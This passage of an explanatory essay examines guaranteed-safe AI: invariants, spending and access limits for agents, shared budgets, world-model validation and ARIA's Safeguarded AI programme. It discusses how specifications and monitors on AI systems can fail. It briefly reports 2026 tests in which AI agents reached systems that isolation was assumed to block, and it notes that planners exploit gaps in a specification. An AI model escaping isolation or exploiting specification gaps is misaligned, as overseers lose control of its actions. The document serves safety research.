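With f = 50 Hz, E = 120 GJ and P = 1.8 GW, the frequency falls by 0.375 Hz per second. If it may fall by at most 0.8 Hz, fast reserves must replace the lost power within about 2.1 seconds.

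An AI system that schedules the generators must therefore keep enough stored energy and fast reserve at every moment to cover the largest single loss, but it doesn't need to forecast which generator will fail. Ammann lists grids among the systems that suit guaranteed-safe AI, because engineers already understand them well. A reserve sized for one loss is too small if two 1.8 GW stations fail together, which also halves the time available to respond. Power lines have their own limits, so keeping the frequency in range does not protect every part of the grid.

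### Spending and access rights of software agents

A spending limit on a software agent looks like the easiest case. The payment system records the exact total, which changes only when a payment goes through. It rejects any payment that would take the total above, say, £1,000, whatever the agent's reasons.

This can still fail if the check and the payment are separate steps. Suppose ten copies of an agent all read a total of £950 at the same moment and each approves a £50 payment. The total becomes £1,450. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. A limit on payments also does not limit losses if the agent can borrow, sign a long contract or sell financial options. These create debts before any payment is made, so the limit must cover everything the agent can commit the company to.

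For access rights, the permitted set is a list of files, accounts and machines, and no operation may add to it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with specifications of this type, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that AI hardware works only in one place or for a limited time. Another of their examples is that a data centre must enforce legal caps on computing power.

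The list has to include indirect access. If an agent can edit a script that an administrator's account runs every night, it effectively has the administrator's rights. Rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read a confidential file and send email can leak the file. In tests during 2026, AI agents reached systems that the testers had assumed isolation would keep them out of. A proof about access covers only the routes in the world model, so overlooking a route is a modelling error.

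### Persuasion, markets and ecosystems

Nobody knows a quantity that meets the requirements for persuasion. Software can count messages or minutes of conversation, but a single message can be enough to do harm. We know of no limit on how fast someone's beliefs can change, and no action that reliably changes them back. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a chatbot's developer cannot know who will eventually read an answer or how they will use it, and that even a true statement or a real photograph can mislead out of context.

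A model could allow for every possible human reaction instead of predicting what people will do, but if one of those reactions is to act dangerously on any advice, the only safe output may be silence. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could write a model of human psychology that is both correct and useful. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

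An invariant can protect a trader without protecting the market. Someone who buys £1 million of shares without borrowing cannot lose more than £1 million, however far the price falls. But if thousands of automated traders follow similar rules, they may all sell at once. Prices can jump from one trade to the next, so there is no reliable limit on how fast they fall.

In an ecosystem, the quantity may be measurable, but the error in the model may be too large to guarantee the invariant. Suppose that a fish stock of N thousand tonnes grows by 0.4N(1 − N/1,000) a year and that boats catch 96 thousand tonnes a year. At N = 400, growth equals the catch, so a stock that starts above 400 stays above it. If the true growth coefficient is 0.38, which is 5% lower, the stock grows by at most 95 thousand tonnes a year. This is less than the catch, so every starting stock eventually collapses.

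Stopping all fishing whenever surveys find fewer than 600 thousand tonnes would be much safer, because without fishing the stock recovers at either growth rate. But this rule needs accurate surveys and protects only one species. Nobody has a single measure for the health of a whole ecosystem, and a newly released organism that spreads by itself may cause harm that no later action can reverse.

### Boundaries between agents

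Some researchers hope to replace separate measures of harm with a more general one. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, proposed the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, which is quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features of possible futures, understandable to people, that can feasibly all be kept close to zero, and that if they are all close to zero, humanity is very probably safe from extinction or a comparable disaster. According to *Safety First*, the idea is attractive because researchers could then define safety without first defining everything that people value.

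Dalrymple's optimism came largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on *boundaries*. A person, an animal or an institution has an inside, an outside and a boundary through which the two affect each other. One mathematical version is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables between the inside and the outside. If we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. An AI system would have to avoid forcing its way across such boundaries.

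This has the form of an invariant that allows no harmful crossings. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports Dalrymple's view that it could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The post also expresses doubt that any finite list of rules would be enough for safety.

Even identifying the boundaries requires judgement. A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through a boundary with the patient's consent, so the specification needs to define consent. A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* points out that some boundaries, such as property rights or the sovereignty of a community, depend on which of several possible lines people prefer.

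Persuasion is also a problem, because speech reaches people through their senses, which are part of the boundary and are supposed to let information in. A rule that blocks all influence would forbid conversation, so a workable rule needs some way to tell manipulation from ordinary speech. This suggests, though only by inference from how boundaries work, that boundaries don't supply the missing quantity for persuasion. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, Dalrymple called the idea his "current best hope", but it is still far from a tested specification.

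### Harm inside the permitted set

An invariant prevents only the harm it describes. A pump that never exceeds 5 mg/L can still deliver the wrong drug, or trigger an allergic reaction at 1 mg/L. The remedy is to add restrictions as people discover other ways things can go wrong, but no proof shows that the list is complete. Ammann suggests using other AI systems to look for gaps by generating surprising cases that the specification permits.

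Gaps in a specification matter more when a system is good at finding them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail in the unusual ones that a powerful planner seeks out.

Optimisation also pushes a system towards the edge of its permitted set. If the specification rewards a pump controller for the drug's effect, the controller may keep the patient close to the 5 mg/L limit all day. This is safe if the limit is right, but leaves no margin if it is slightly too high. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising them further. Such a safety specification doesn't push the system to the edge, but the system's ordinary task still can.

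A similar effect makes the world model less trustworthy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally risky plans, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. On average, the plan that looks safest will look about 2.5 units safer than it is. The proof therefore needs a bound on the worst error in the permitted set, not the average error.

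### Separate budgets that fail together

Limits that work separately can fail in combination. If two pumps give the same patient the same drug, each capped at 5 mg per hour, the concentration can reach 10 mg/L. Limits on different drugs can also fail together. The proof for the first drug assumed an elimination rate constant of at least 0.1 per hour. If a second drug slows the first drug's removal below that rate, the proof no longer applies, even if both pumps stay within their limits.

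AI systems that each obey their own limit can still break a shared limit together, and this is more likely when there are many of them. A thousand home batteries, each limited to drawing 5 kW, can together draw 5 MW if their controllers all respond to the same cheap tariff. That would overload a local line rated at 3 MW. The simplest solution is a shared budget, in which each controller must reserve part of the 3 MW before it draws any power.

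A shared budget does not help when the systems amplify each other's actions. The small-gain theorem can rule out such amplification in some physical networks, but this requires measuring how strongly each part responds to the others, and nobody has these measurements for AI agents that negotiate or exchange messages. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers, is on the reading list of ARIA's programme for mathematically assured AI. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that each part stays within certain limits, given assumed limits on the other parts. The combined proof is valid only if the proven limits satisfy all the assumptions.

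### Whether anyone can validate the model

Dickson doubts that world models can support strong guarantees about physical systems. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only faults in the code, not the landing itself or a defective transistor. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions. He also argues that a proof about a machine has limited value unless inspectors can confirm that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

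Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that guaranteeing a machine never makes a harmful virus would require simulating the virus in an entire human body for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit. Ammann proposes an easier check: whether any of the virus's proteins can bind to a protein on the surface of human cells and let the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it tests one step necessary for infection instead of forecasting the disease.

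Ammann's question is better, but it may still be too hard to answer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes the biology such proposals require as "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann's question also covers only infection by viruses. Cholera bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, so a synthesis machine would need further checks for other kinds of harm.

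Some of the dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson thinks most advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead require a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. This answers the objection that advocates promise perfection, but the limit is only as reliable as the model used to derive it.

Ammann also proposes software that compares the running system's observations with the model and switches to a backup when they disagree. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring and a guarantee are compatible if the guarantee is conditional, because the monitor then checks the conditions. But monitoring helps only if the discrepancy appears before the harm. If a patient on a drug pump starts to remove the drug half as fast, there are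 hours of warning, while a persuasive message may give none.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making this measurement part of the guarantee. In its example, a delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse, and its model predicts that the route is safe because the model has no data on the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has measured the model's error on it. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a working system. Measurements made during normal operation also cannot rule out a rare event.

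### Where the work stands in late 2026

Hatfield-Dodds also calls guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The main public attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 under Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it.

The programme has since narrowed its range of applications. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it cancelled a planned team for developing machine-learning methods because Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon in ordinary AI models anyway. The £18 million for that team went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA will also not run a planned second funding call for physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, although projects from the first call will continue to their scheduled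 end.

The Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI systems should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies their output. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement to be less likely than before. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that verified software can resist attack. In an earlier American programme, a formally verified operating-system kernel called seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

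The thesis still plans to use invariants, and includes Lyapunov and barrier functions among the certificates that its tools should store and check. It lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. It also acknowledges that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to spend more of their effort checking the specifications and assumptions.

ARIA opened a new *Safeguarded AI* funding call on 4 September 2026 for security-critical software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system. ARIA plans to notify the first applicants on 30 November 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
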